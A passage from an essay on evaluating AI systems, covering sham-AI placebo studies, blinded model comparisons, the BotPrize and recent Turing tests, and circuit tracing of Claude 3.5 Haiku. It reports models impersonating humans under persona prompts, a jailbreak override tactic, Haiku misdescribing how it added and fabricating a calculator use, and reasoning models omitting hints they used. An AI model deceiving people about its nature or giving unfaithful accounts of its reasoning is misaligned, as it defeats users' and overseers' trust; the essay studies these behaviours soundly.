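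People who believed that the AI responded to mistakes expected to do better than the group with no AI, and afterwards they still thought they had done better. The webcam story had no clear effect on either judgement. Both groups with a supposed AI agreed more than the third group that the difficulty had adapted well. Anyone in the first group could have tested their story by making a mistake and seeing whether the next word got easier, but people believed it anyway. The three groups solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles, with no significant difference between them.

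In a second experiment, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam story and 40 with no AI. They expected to solve 24 with the supposed AI and 21 without it, and afterwards they again rated their performance higher with it. But they solved 61% of the puzzles in both conditions, and the supposed help did not make the work feel easier.

In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tried to lower people's expectations of a sham AI. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen, with the AI either "active" or "inactive". About half had read that the system was unreliable, worsened performance and increased stress, but they still expected to do better with it active. An online follow-up with 90 people got a similar result, though participants who had to prove they understood the warning expected the AI to make them only faster, not more accurate.

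Performance did improve slightly in the letter task. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average with the sham AI active and 611 with it inactive, and their accuracy was 90.1% and 89.4%, respectively. Belief in the AI may not have caused the improvement. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system, and believers did not speed up more than doubters.

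Across these experiments, telling people about an AI usually raised their expectations of it and sometimes their estimates of their own performance. Measured performance changed little or not at all, except for the scores in *Nightmares*. An evaluator who wants to know whether a tool helps should therefore give more weight to the number of puzzles solved than to the number of people who say it helped them.

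### Calling a model a companion

The survey of 470 US adults about what language models can do, discussed earlier with ELIZA, was also an experiment. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch one of three five-minute videos or no video. All three videos began with the same introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines with inner workings, another as tools for certain tasks, and the third as companions with intentions of their own.

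On the seven-point scale, people who had watched the companion video rated the models' cognitive abilities, such as remembering things, at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. They rated emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. Some of the difference may come from people repeating what they had just heard, but the effect remained when the researchers left out the five abilities that the video mentioned.

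The change was limited. Even after the companion video, emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, and ratings for bodily capacities such as feeling tired did not change. The companion group also trusted the models' answers less than the tool group did, so the video had not simply made people more enthusiastic about AI.

Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of behaviour. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The companion video again raised ratings of mental abilities, but it did not make people more likely to follow Theta's advice. Agreement was between 74% and 77% in all four groups. The machine video reduced agreement when Theta's explanation contradicted itself, to 57% compared with 62% across all the groups.

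A description can therefore change what people say a model is without changing how much they rely on it, at least in a short, low-stakes task. Using the model can also weaken the description's effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated the model after working with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated it before.

### Blinding a comparison of models

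In a blind drug trial, patients don't know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. In a double-blind trial, the staff who deal with them don't know either, so they can't accidentally reveal which one a patient is getting. Denisova and Cairns recommend double-blind tests for new game features. Tests in which people rate AI models need three similar precautions.

The first is to hide the models' names, as LMArena does until people have voted. This may not be enough, because a model can have a recognisable style, like the chatty, emoji-filled answers of Meta's experimental Llama 4. Evaluators can check whether raters still recognise the models by asking them to guess which one they used and seeing if the guesses are better than chance.

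The second is a sham condition, in which people believe they have a new feature but don't. Suppose users given a new memory feature and a description of it rate an assistant 5.8 out of 7, users given only the description rate it 5.6, and users given neither rate it 5.0. The feature itself then accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.8-point difference. Researchers can avoid lying by telling all users that they may or may not have the feature.

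The third is to record people's predictions before they use the system. The evaluator can then see whether their later ratings follow what they experienced or what they had expected. Evaluators should also write down their own predictions and how they will analyse the results, so that they can't pick a favourable measure later.

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, took the second and third precautions in a test of a computer mouse. The first did not apply because there were no competing models whose names they could hide. Each of 28 students used the same ordinary mouse three times, once with no special description, once described as using AI to predict their movements, and once described as using AI to read signals from their body. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.61 for the plain mouse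 to 5.57 and 5.64 for the supposed AI versions. Speed, accuracy, workload and usability ratings did not change significantly, though a study of this size could miss small effects.

In interviews, participants called the supposedly predictive version "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected a trick. A company that had built a real AI mouse would probably have taken the same comments as evidence that it worked. Because this mouse had no AI, von Felten and colleagues could attribute the comments to expectation, or to practice, as one participant suggested.

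Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, ran a similar test with a language model. Participants chose between two models with the same made-up name, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. A group of 173 people also saw energy ratings, which favoured the three-star model. In that group, people who chose the three-star model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower than those who chose the five-star one. This looks like a placebo effect, but because people chose their own label, those who picked the efficient model may have been harder to please from the start. Assigning the labels at random would show which explanation is right.

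Many evaluations now use AI models as judges, and hiding names doesn't always make them impartial either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight AI judges rank answers to the same 200 questions, first with the models' names hidden and then with them shown. With the names hidden, the judges favoured their own model's answers by 1.24 places on average. Showing the names reduced this by only 0.09 places. Names mattered much more in an earlier test, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), where Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% without labels to 51% with them. Evaluators should therefore hide names and also avoid letting a model judge a contest in which it is competing.

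## The BotPrize (2012) and the Turing test (2025): machines judged human more often than people

A blind comparison hides which model people are using, and a Turing test also hides whether they are dealing with a machine. In two such tests, one inside a video game and the other by text chat, judges took the winning programs for human more often than they did real people.

### Judging with a gun

The BotPrize was a competition for bots, programs that play a game in place of a person. They played Unreal Tournament 2004, a fast shooter in which players score points by killing one another in an arena. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) set out the idea that a bot should play like a person rather than talk like one. The best entry fooled two of the five judges in the first contest, in 2008, and one judge in 2009.

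By 2012 the judging took place during play. Bots and a similar number of people fought in the same matches, and every player carried a "judging gun" as well as the usual weapons. Players fired it one way to tag an opponent as human and another way to tag it as a bot. A player's humanness was the percentage of the tags it received that were "human". Any bot that scored above 50% would win the grand prize, and two did that year.

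| Player | Tags that said "human" |
|---|---|
| MirrorBot | 52.2% |
| UT^2 | 51.9% |
| Human players (average) | about 41% |
| The game's standard bots (average) | about 37% |
| ICE-CIG2012 | 36.0% |
| NeuroBot | 26.1% |
| GladiatorBot | 21.7% |
| AMISBot | 16.0% |

The scores of the six entries come from *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, who built UT^2. The standard bots' score comes from a much weaker source, a reader's comment on the official results under Slashdot's *Two Teams Win the BotPrize* (2012). The figure is plausible, though, because Schrum and colleagues had reported much the same for 2010 and concluded in their slides that the standard, or "native", bots were better. That year the standard bots scored 35.4% and the best entry 31.8%.

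Either winning bot would have fallen below 50% with one fewer "human" tag. UT^2 received 27 tags and MirrorBot 23, and their percentages fit 14 and 12 "human" tags respectively. Risto Miikkulainen, who led the Texas team, said the result was "not a fluke", and UT^2 had won a similar contest shortly before. But with only 27 tags, its true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. That range is narrow enough to distinguish UT^2 from the weakest entries, but too wide to show that it seemed more human than the people did.

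### Borrowed movements and a limited aim

Mihai Polceanu, a Romanian doctoral student in France, built MirrorBot. When it met another player, it copied that player's movements in real time, so if the player dodged and jumped in a human way, the bot did too. A judge facing MirrorBot was therefore partly watching a copy of their own play. The bot had no long-term memory, so it navigated the map by a standard method of steering from point to point. Polceanu told TechRaptor's *Unreal Turing Test* that he had adjusted this method to hide signs of a bot, such as brief stops at each point.

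UT^2 worked through a list of behaviours in order of priority, much like a behaviour tree. Getting unstuck came first, because a bot that keeps running into a wall is easy to recognise as a bot. The team had recorded the paths that people took through each level, and when the bot got stuck, it replayed a recording that started nearby. It also replayed recordings to explore. If it had no recording for that spot, it used an ordinary route search instead.

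The team evolved a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, to control the bot in fights. They tested many networks, kept the ones that did the most damage, took the least and bumped into the fewest walls, and made randomly altered copies of them for the next round. Jacob Schrum explained in UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) that a bot evolved only to eliminate enemies would develop perfect aim, "which is not very human-like". The team therefore made UT^2's shots less accurate when it was moving fast or the target was far away. The bot also imitated grudges by chasing one opponent when it would have done better to break off, and acted as if it were taking part in the judging.

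These imperfections were deliberate. The team made the bot a worse shot to help it do better in the contest, so a low humanness score could mean that a bot was too skilled. Game companies don't always want human-like opponents. Steve Polge, lead programmer at the company that made Unreal Tournament, told MIT Technology Review that "humans can be pretty annoying and obnoxious opponents".

Testing each bot in a different setting would have shown how far its humanness extended. UT^2's recordings belonged to particular levels, so an evaluator could have put it in a new level to see whether it still passed. For MirrorBot, judges could have watched it fight a standard bot. It would have had only a bot's movements to copy, so its score should have fallen if copying had made it convincing.

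### What the judges got wrong

A human score of 41% means that when judges tagged a real person, they called that person a bot 59% of the time, which is worse than chance. But they recognised AMISBot as a bot 84% of the time. They seem to have leaned towards answering "bot", which helped them identify clumsy bots but also led them to mislabel people. If a judge with these error rates met people half the time and each of the six entries equally often the rest of the time, just over half of their verdicts would be right.

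The calculation from the opening section shows that a "human" tag was weak evidence that a player was a person. If judges call 41% of people and 37% of standard bots human, the tag raises the probability that a player is a person from 50% to 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.37), or about 53%. If the player is either a person or one of the two winning bots, the tag lowers that probability to about 44%.

Why people scored so badly is less clear. One Slashdot reader observed that very good players resemble robots, because they know the map by heart and follow a fixed route past every useful item. Another noticed that the ranking of people by how human they seemed was the reverse of their ranking as judges. Similarly, in 2010 the two people with the highest humanness scores were the two least accurate judges. Perhaps people who judged carefully stood back and watched more than an ordinary player would.

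If so, the judging gun changed the behaviour it was meant to assess. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* criticises such tests more generally because they typically alter the game and so risk a biased result. Schrum and colleagues raised the same concern in 2011, asking whether the contest rewarded bots for behaving like people or like judges.

### Two witnesses, five minutes

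In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a Turing test that avoids the bias towards answering "bot". They first published it as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and the final version is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). An interrogator chats on a split screen with two witnesses at once, a person and a program, who both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator has to say which is the person. Even an interrogator who suspects both has to choose one, so anyone who picks the program also judges the real person to be a machine.

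A program's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chooses it as the human. Guessing would give 50%. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses publicly before running the tests, so they couldn't change the pass mark afterwards. They also delayed the programs' replies according to length, since an instant paragraph would have shown that the writer was a program.

The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. They played 1,023 games in total, and the median game had eight messages.

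| Witness | Instructions | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | Plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

### One model, two sets of instructions

GPT-4.5 appears twice in the table, and its overall win rate is 37 points higher in one row than in the other. The only change was to the prompt, the written instructions the model received before the conversation.

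Even the plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the model the rules, a description of the screen, recent news, and facts that the other participants would know, such as what Prolific was paying them. The persona prompt added an instruction to respond as a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

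The persona changed how GPT-4.5 behaved, and interrogators responded to that. Instructions like these don't make a model better at mathematics or deepen its understanding of the world. GPT-4.5's general intelligence, whatever its level, was the same in both rows, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

GPT-4.5's performance with the plain prompt understated its competence. It could pass for human, but it did not work out for itself which kind of human to be. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". Jones and Bergen worked that out by trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and keeping the combinations that did best. The main experiments used new games, so the 73% is not just the luckiest result of that search, but the researchers deserve some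 of the credit for choosing a shy young person.

Weizenbaum had supplied ELIZA's apparent insight in much the same way, but the persona prompt only described how to behave, and the model composed its own answers to whatever the interrogator asked. The model mattered too, since LLaMa 3.1 gained only 18 points from the same persona.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This is a good argument that such a system can pass. But GPT-4.5's score changes with the prompt, so evaluators would have to report the two together and could not treat the score as a property of the model alone.

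The persona prompt also makes it unfair to compare GPT-4.5's 73% with GPT-4o's 21%, as UC San Diego's announcement does when it describes the older model as performing far worse. GPT-4o was not given the persona in this study. In an earlier and easier test, where interrogators met one witness at a time, a persona had helped GPT-4o pass as human 77% of the time. The fair comparison is on the plain prompt, where GPT-4.5 scored 36% and GPT-4o 21%.

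### Why ELIZA was there

If a program has a 50% win rate, either it is very convincing or the interrogators aren't paying attention. The study included ELIZA to distinguish between these explanations. Interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so on the whole they were trying and the set-up gave them enough information to judge. Random guessing also can't explain a 73% win rate, since it pulls every win rate towards 50%.

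Even so, interrogators judged ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to be the human instead of a real person in nearly a quarter of its games. Some may have been careless or gullible, but others chose ELIZA because it was nothing like the polite, helpful chatbots they knew. One wrote "they were sarcastic" and another "I don't think AI would be so rude". These interrogators were comparing ELIZA with their idea of how an AI talks, not crediting it with understanding as its first users supposedly did.

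On the plain prompt, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. If win rate measured ability, two large language models that could write working programs and explain their reasoning would be about as able as a program that matches keywords. That conclusion would be under-attribution, the opposite of the error people cite this test to illustrate.

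### What worked for the interrogators

In 61% of games, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or studies, and in half of games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

Interrogators often asked about the weather or human experiences, but these questions were among the least effective, perhaps because models are trained on many descriptions of what love or the wind feels like. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it was told before. Few people tried either. Jones and Bergen caution that these tricks may not have caused the success, because the people who thought of them may have been better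 interrogators anyway. Assigning strategies to interrogators at random would show whether the tricks themselves helped.

The students were harder to fool than the Prolific group and asked more questions about logic and mathematics. But they were more accurate with nearly every strategy, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the difference. They and their human witnesses also went to the same university and could ask each other about slang or places to eat on campus. Even with that advantage, they chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student 69% of the time.

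Interrogators most often based their verdicts on the style of the writing (27%), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Some said they could just tell. Interrogators were usually right when they judged a witness human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know", which was among the most accurate reasons given.

Ignorance makes a witness seem human in conversation, much as poor aim makes a player seem human in Unreal Tournament. Modern models know far more than any individual, so a witness that answers every question correctly reveals that it is a machine. Bergen attributed the models' success to their making mistakes like a human would. Judges can treat ignorance as a sign of a human only while models don't imitate it, and telling a model to plead ignorance is as easy as telling it to use slang.

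### Longer conversations and other judges

Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen ran another preregistered test with 15-minute games. It had 205 new participants from Prolific and 396 games in total. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so its newer model GPT-5 played the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Both language models passed again, but the extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games on Prolific, and ELIZA 27%. LLaMa's nine-point drop could be chance, but interrogators had also done better against it within the five-minute games when the conversation lasted longer. GPT-5's lower score is weak evidence about the effect of time, because the model changed as well as the time limit.

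Similar tests have had similar results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a preregistered Turing test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That met the criterion for a pass, but with so few games, the true difference between right and wrong verdicts could be as much as a third of all games, in either direction.

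*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) used group discussions instead of interviews. People had to tell real online discussions from ones written by a model, and the length of the discussion did not significantly affect their accuracy. They did worse against Llama 3 70B than against GPT-4o, which was the stronger model on most tests of ability at the time. This is another sign that the more capable model is not always the one that sounds more human.

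Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts as judges. They found that participants who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were no better than others at identifying the AI. But knowing about chatbots does not give someone practice at detecting them, and participants never learned whether their verdicts were right. Jones and Bergen suggest testing specialists in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback.

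AI judges don't look like a solution so far. In an experiment reported in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026), seven chatbots acted as judges and identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has turned 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's study into a benchmark that researchers can use to test other automated judges.

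### Where the pass mark goes

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction and not his criterion for passing, though people often treat it as one. By that figure, GPT-4.5 would have passed even on the plain prompt, since interrogators identified it correctly 64% of the time, while ELIZA would have failed at 77%.

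Jones and Bergen set a stricter criterion, that interrogators should not do significantly better than chance. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 met it in the Prolific group, where it won 42% of its games, but not among the students, where it won 28%. A smaller study makes this criterion easier to pass, because with few games even a clear weakness may not reach statistical significance. The finding that GPT-4.5 with a persona won significantly *more* than half its games in both groups is therefore stronger evidence.

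But a win rate of 73% also means that interrogators could tell the witnesses apart. If they couldn't, they would have been right about half the time. They were right only 27% of the time, so they had noticed a difference but misinterpreted it. Reversing their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of games.

Jones and Bergen reply that real people differ too. If two humans competed as witnesses, one might win regularly because of their personality or writing style. On this view, interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI, and a program can fit their idea of a person better than most people do. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses, who had no persona to play, might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. A study that gave human witnesses a persona would show how much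 of the model's lead came from better instructions.

### Intelligence, imitation or poor judging

Turing argued that if we can't tell a machine from a person in conversation, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Critics have long objected that a machine could pass with every reply stored in advance, and that people are too easily impressed. Jones and Bergen take a middle position, describing the test as a measure of humanlikeness, which seemed to require mostly intelligence in 1950 but now seems to require mostly social skill, because computers have become so good at the things Turing thought would expose them.

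In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues that there is no single Turing test, only many Turing-like tests, and that it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many of them with many judges. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats with a system and takes it to be intelligent, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for the features of intelligence that it lacks. Rapaport calls the first kind of judge credulous and the second incredulous, and thinks they can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

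Jones and Bergen's interrogators fall between the two. They weren't credulous, since they knew one witness was a machine and were trying to identify it, but most of them relied on small talk. The result shows that GPT-4.5 could pass as human in a suspicious but friendly conversation, but we don't know how it would have done against a determined expert.

Rapaport also thinks that Turing was right to set aside what intelligence "really is". In his view, the practical question is whether people take a system to be intelligent, because they then act on what it tells them. He does not think a pass makes it wise to act on a language model's answers, which he regards as untrustworthy. That judgment is too sweeping for the strongest models of late 2026, but he is right that passing a Turing test is no evidence of reliability. The test does not check whether the witness's statements are true, and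 a model playing a persona makes some of them up.

Jones and Bergen concede that style, such as slang and lower-case letters, played a part in the persona's success. They argue that it can't fully explain the result, because a winner has to seem more human than the actual person in the next window. This argument is not quite conclusive, because interrogators who decide mainly by style can decide a direct comparison that way too. A better reason to think the models did more is that they kept up a coherent conversation on whatever subject the interrogator chose. ELIZA also had an unusual style but usually lost.

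An experiment could separate the effect of the persona's style from the effect of what it said. Software would rewrite every witness's messages in the same neutral style before the interrogator saw them, a stronger version of the style control that LMArena applies to its votes. If GPT-4.5's win rate then fell from 73% to about 36%, the persona's advantage would have come from style. If it stayed near 73%, the advantage would have come from the content of the replies, such as what the character admitted to not knowing.

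The finding about deception would stand either way. Jones and Bergen used publicly available models and a persona that anyone could write, and most people picked the machine over a human even though they were trying to spot it. People outside the laboratory usually aren't looking for a machine. *Who are you?* also describes an online game, played by over 1.5 million people, in which players chatted with one partner for two minutes and then had to say whether it was a person or a bot. When the partner was a bot, players were right only 60% of the time, even though they had been told it might be one.

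## Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025): an addition done one way and explained another

A judge in a Turing test sees only what a program types. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that this can't settle whether the program is intelligent, because a machine with no intelligence could type the same things.

Block imagined programmers writing out every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores these conversations. When a judge types a sentence, it picks at random a conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. It does the same with each later sentence. The machine would pass any hour-long test, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the cleverness would belong to the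 programmer who thought of it.

### How large the table would be

Block himself raised the obvious objection. If there are 10^15 meaningful English sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, then there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was arguing against the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and one imaginable machine with that capacity but no intelligence is enough to refute it. He also suggested ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to an 850-word vocabulary or combining a small table with ELIZA's tricks, but conceded that a long enough conversation would defeat them all.

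Size matters to evaluators because they test machines that exist. Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that any real program that passes a demanding Turing test must be doing something more interesting than looking up replies.

The same argument is easier to follow with sums. A table of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries and would fit on any phone. For numbers of up to ten digits, there are 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^20 pairs. Gilestro puts the storage needed for Llama 3.1 70B, a fairly large language model, at about 140 gigabytes. If that model stored only answers to sums, at one byte each, it would have room for the answers to about one pair in 700 million. So a model of that size that gets a hundred randomly chosen long sums right is not looking them up.

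This rules out a table of finished answers, but a general method can include a smaller table. Children who add in columns use a memorised table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. The argument also doesn't show that a model worked out any particular answer. It could easily have stored the answer to 36 + 59, and finding out whether it did requires examining the model's internal computation.

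### Tracing 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Nobody programmed it to add. As Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains, models learn their own strategies during training, and their developers don't understand most of those strategies.

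A single neuron in such a model often has several unrelated functions, so neurons are hard to interpret directly. The researchers instead trained a replacement for them, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". For a given prompt, the researchers traced how features strengthened or weakened one another on the way to the answer, then removed the weak links and grouped similar features.

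The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers suppressed or boosted a group of features in the real model and checked whether the answer changed as the diagram predicted.

For example, Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as it should if it was using the state to find the capital. The diagram also had direct links from Dallas to Austin. Haiku seems to have reasoned in two steps and used a remembered shortcut at the same time, so it would have been a mistake to ask which of the two it did.

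For addition, the team recorded when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. On 36 + 59, they found paths running in parallel:

- **Rough size:** a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

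Together, the estimate and the last digit are enough to give the answer without a carrying step. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate can be off by almost 5 and still lead to the right answer.

The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. The answer was still in the nineties, but its last digit was that of 9 plus 9. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, whereas the same logic, adding 6 to 6, predicts 92.

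### The method the model described

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers also traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so Haiku had not switched to carrying. Its explanation correctly showed why the answer is 95 but misdescribed how Haiku had found it.

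Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating training text in which people described their own methods. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps led to correct predictions. Its explanation may therefore not match its method, just as the soldiers' lines in F.E.A.R., which the program chose after the decision, did not have to match the reasons for it.

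People also give false explanations of their own behaviour. An earlier version of Gilestro's paper describes patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" to the half that does not control speech, a patient got up and walked. Asked why, the patient said something like "I wanted to get a drink." The patient made up the explanation but had read the word. Likewise, Haiku's false explanation is not evidence that it can't add.

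### When written steps are real steps

Haiku gave its answer before its explanation. A model that writes out its steps before answering can use them, because the text it has written becomes part of its input. Whether it uses them varies, and Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases.

In the first problem, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The diagram showed it taking the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. The other two problems required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers saw no sign of a calculation and concluded that Haiku was probably guessing, though they could not rule out a calculation that their tools had missed.

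In the last case, the problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5, and according to the prompt, a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku worked backwards from that answer, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true value is about 0.76, so a reader checking quickly might well have accepted the step.

The researchers confirmed this by changing the suggested answer, a test anyone can run without seeing inside the model. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning always arrived at the number the prompt suggested. In the square-root problem, Haiku still found that the square root of 64 is 8, despite some second-guessing.

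These three cases show that written reasoning can be genuine or invented, but not how often each happens. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from another team at Anthropic, measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out a hint that changed their answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and picked out the cases where the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

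An evaluator can learn very little from a model's failure to mention a hint. Suppose an evaluator thinks a hint is equally likely to have determined an answer or not, and that the model leaves out 75% of the hints it uses and never mentions one it hasn't used. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint determined the answer falls only from 50% to 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or about 43%. The 75% figure doesn't mean that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false, because the questions were designed to tempt the models, and a model can leave out a hint while reporting its other steps accurately.

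A model's internal activity can sometimes reveal what its text leaves out. Gilestro describes 2026 work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained a system to describe that activity in ordinary words. Some of the descriptions indicated that the model was representing its situation as a possible test, even though it had not written this. The researchers checked the descriptions by using them to alter the model's activity, and its behaviour changed as they had predicted.

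### The same feature in a list of references

Haiku's way of adding could still be a routine used only for prompts that look like arithmetic. To check, Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the "6 plus 9" feature was active. They found it in a table of astronomical observations, where each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6. The model had to predict the end time, which was minute 45. They also found the feature in a table of costs that rose by a steady amount.

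The most surprising place the "6 plus 9" feature appeared was a list of scientific references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku had to predict the year. The journal has published one volume a year since 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The text doesn't present this as an addition problem. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

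This is much better evidence of generality than another correct sum. Haiku could have memorised the date of that volume, but a memorised date should not have changed to 1998 when the researchers altered a feature for adding final digits. The model also used its addition features for intermediate results. In (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9 by default. When the context shows that there is more to calculate, they also pass the 9 to the multiplication, and Haiku answers 27.

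So Haiku's addition carries over to new settings, but the study doesn't show that it carries over to longer numbers. The last-digit path would work for numbers of any length, but the rough estimate would not, because it has to be within 5 of the right answer. That is easy when the sum is about 92, but when the sum is about ten billion, the estimate would have to be almost exact. A model that gets long sums right must be doing something else as well, perhaps working through the numbers in pieces.

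Researchers disagree about whether other language models add using a single general method. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics", many rules of thumb that each push towards certain answers, rather than one general algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them much like moving the hand of a clock. A collection of rules of thumb is more likely than a general algorithm to fail outside the range it was trained on. Haiku's rough-size features look like such a collection, since each covers only a limited range.

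A small network can learn a method that researchers understand completely. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports that a network trained to add numbers with a given number of digits was fully verified. The researchers then inserted this network into a larger, untrained one and trained the combination to subtract as well as add. The combined network reused much of the addition circuitry for both tasks. Nobody has verified a commercial language model nearly as completely as the addition network.

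### What the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The researchers call their examples existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in at least one context, and say they can't guarantee that it operates in others.

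Some of the gaps are systematic. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the real model exactly, so the researchers have to add "error" terms that they can't interpret. The method also takes as given which parts of the text the model attends to and doesn't explain why. In the cosine problem, it shows Haiku working backwards from the suggested answer but not why Haiku used the suggestion.

For this reason, a clean diagram is weak evidence that a model has no hidden reasoning. The researchers write that finding no problem with their method should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous. The method's limits can also make a model look less general than it is, because the method may split one concept into several narrow features, so two tasks can share a mechanism without appearing to. The sharing that the researchers found is therefore a minimum.

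Others can now check this kind of work. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* announced the release of tools that work on small public models, including Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies the method to GPT-2 Small, an older model, and to a task whose mechanism other researchers had worked out in 2023. That is a sensible choice because the diagram can be compared with the known mechanism.

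### Which mechanisms unmask an imitation

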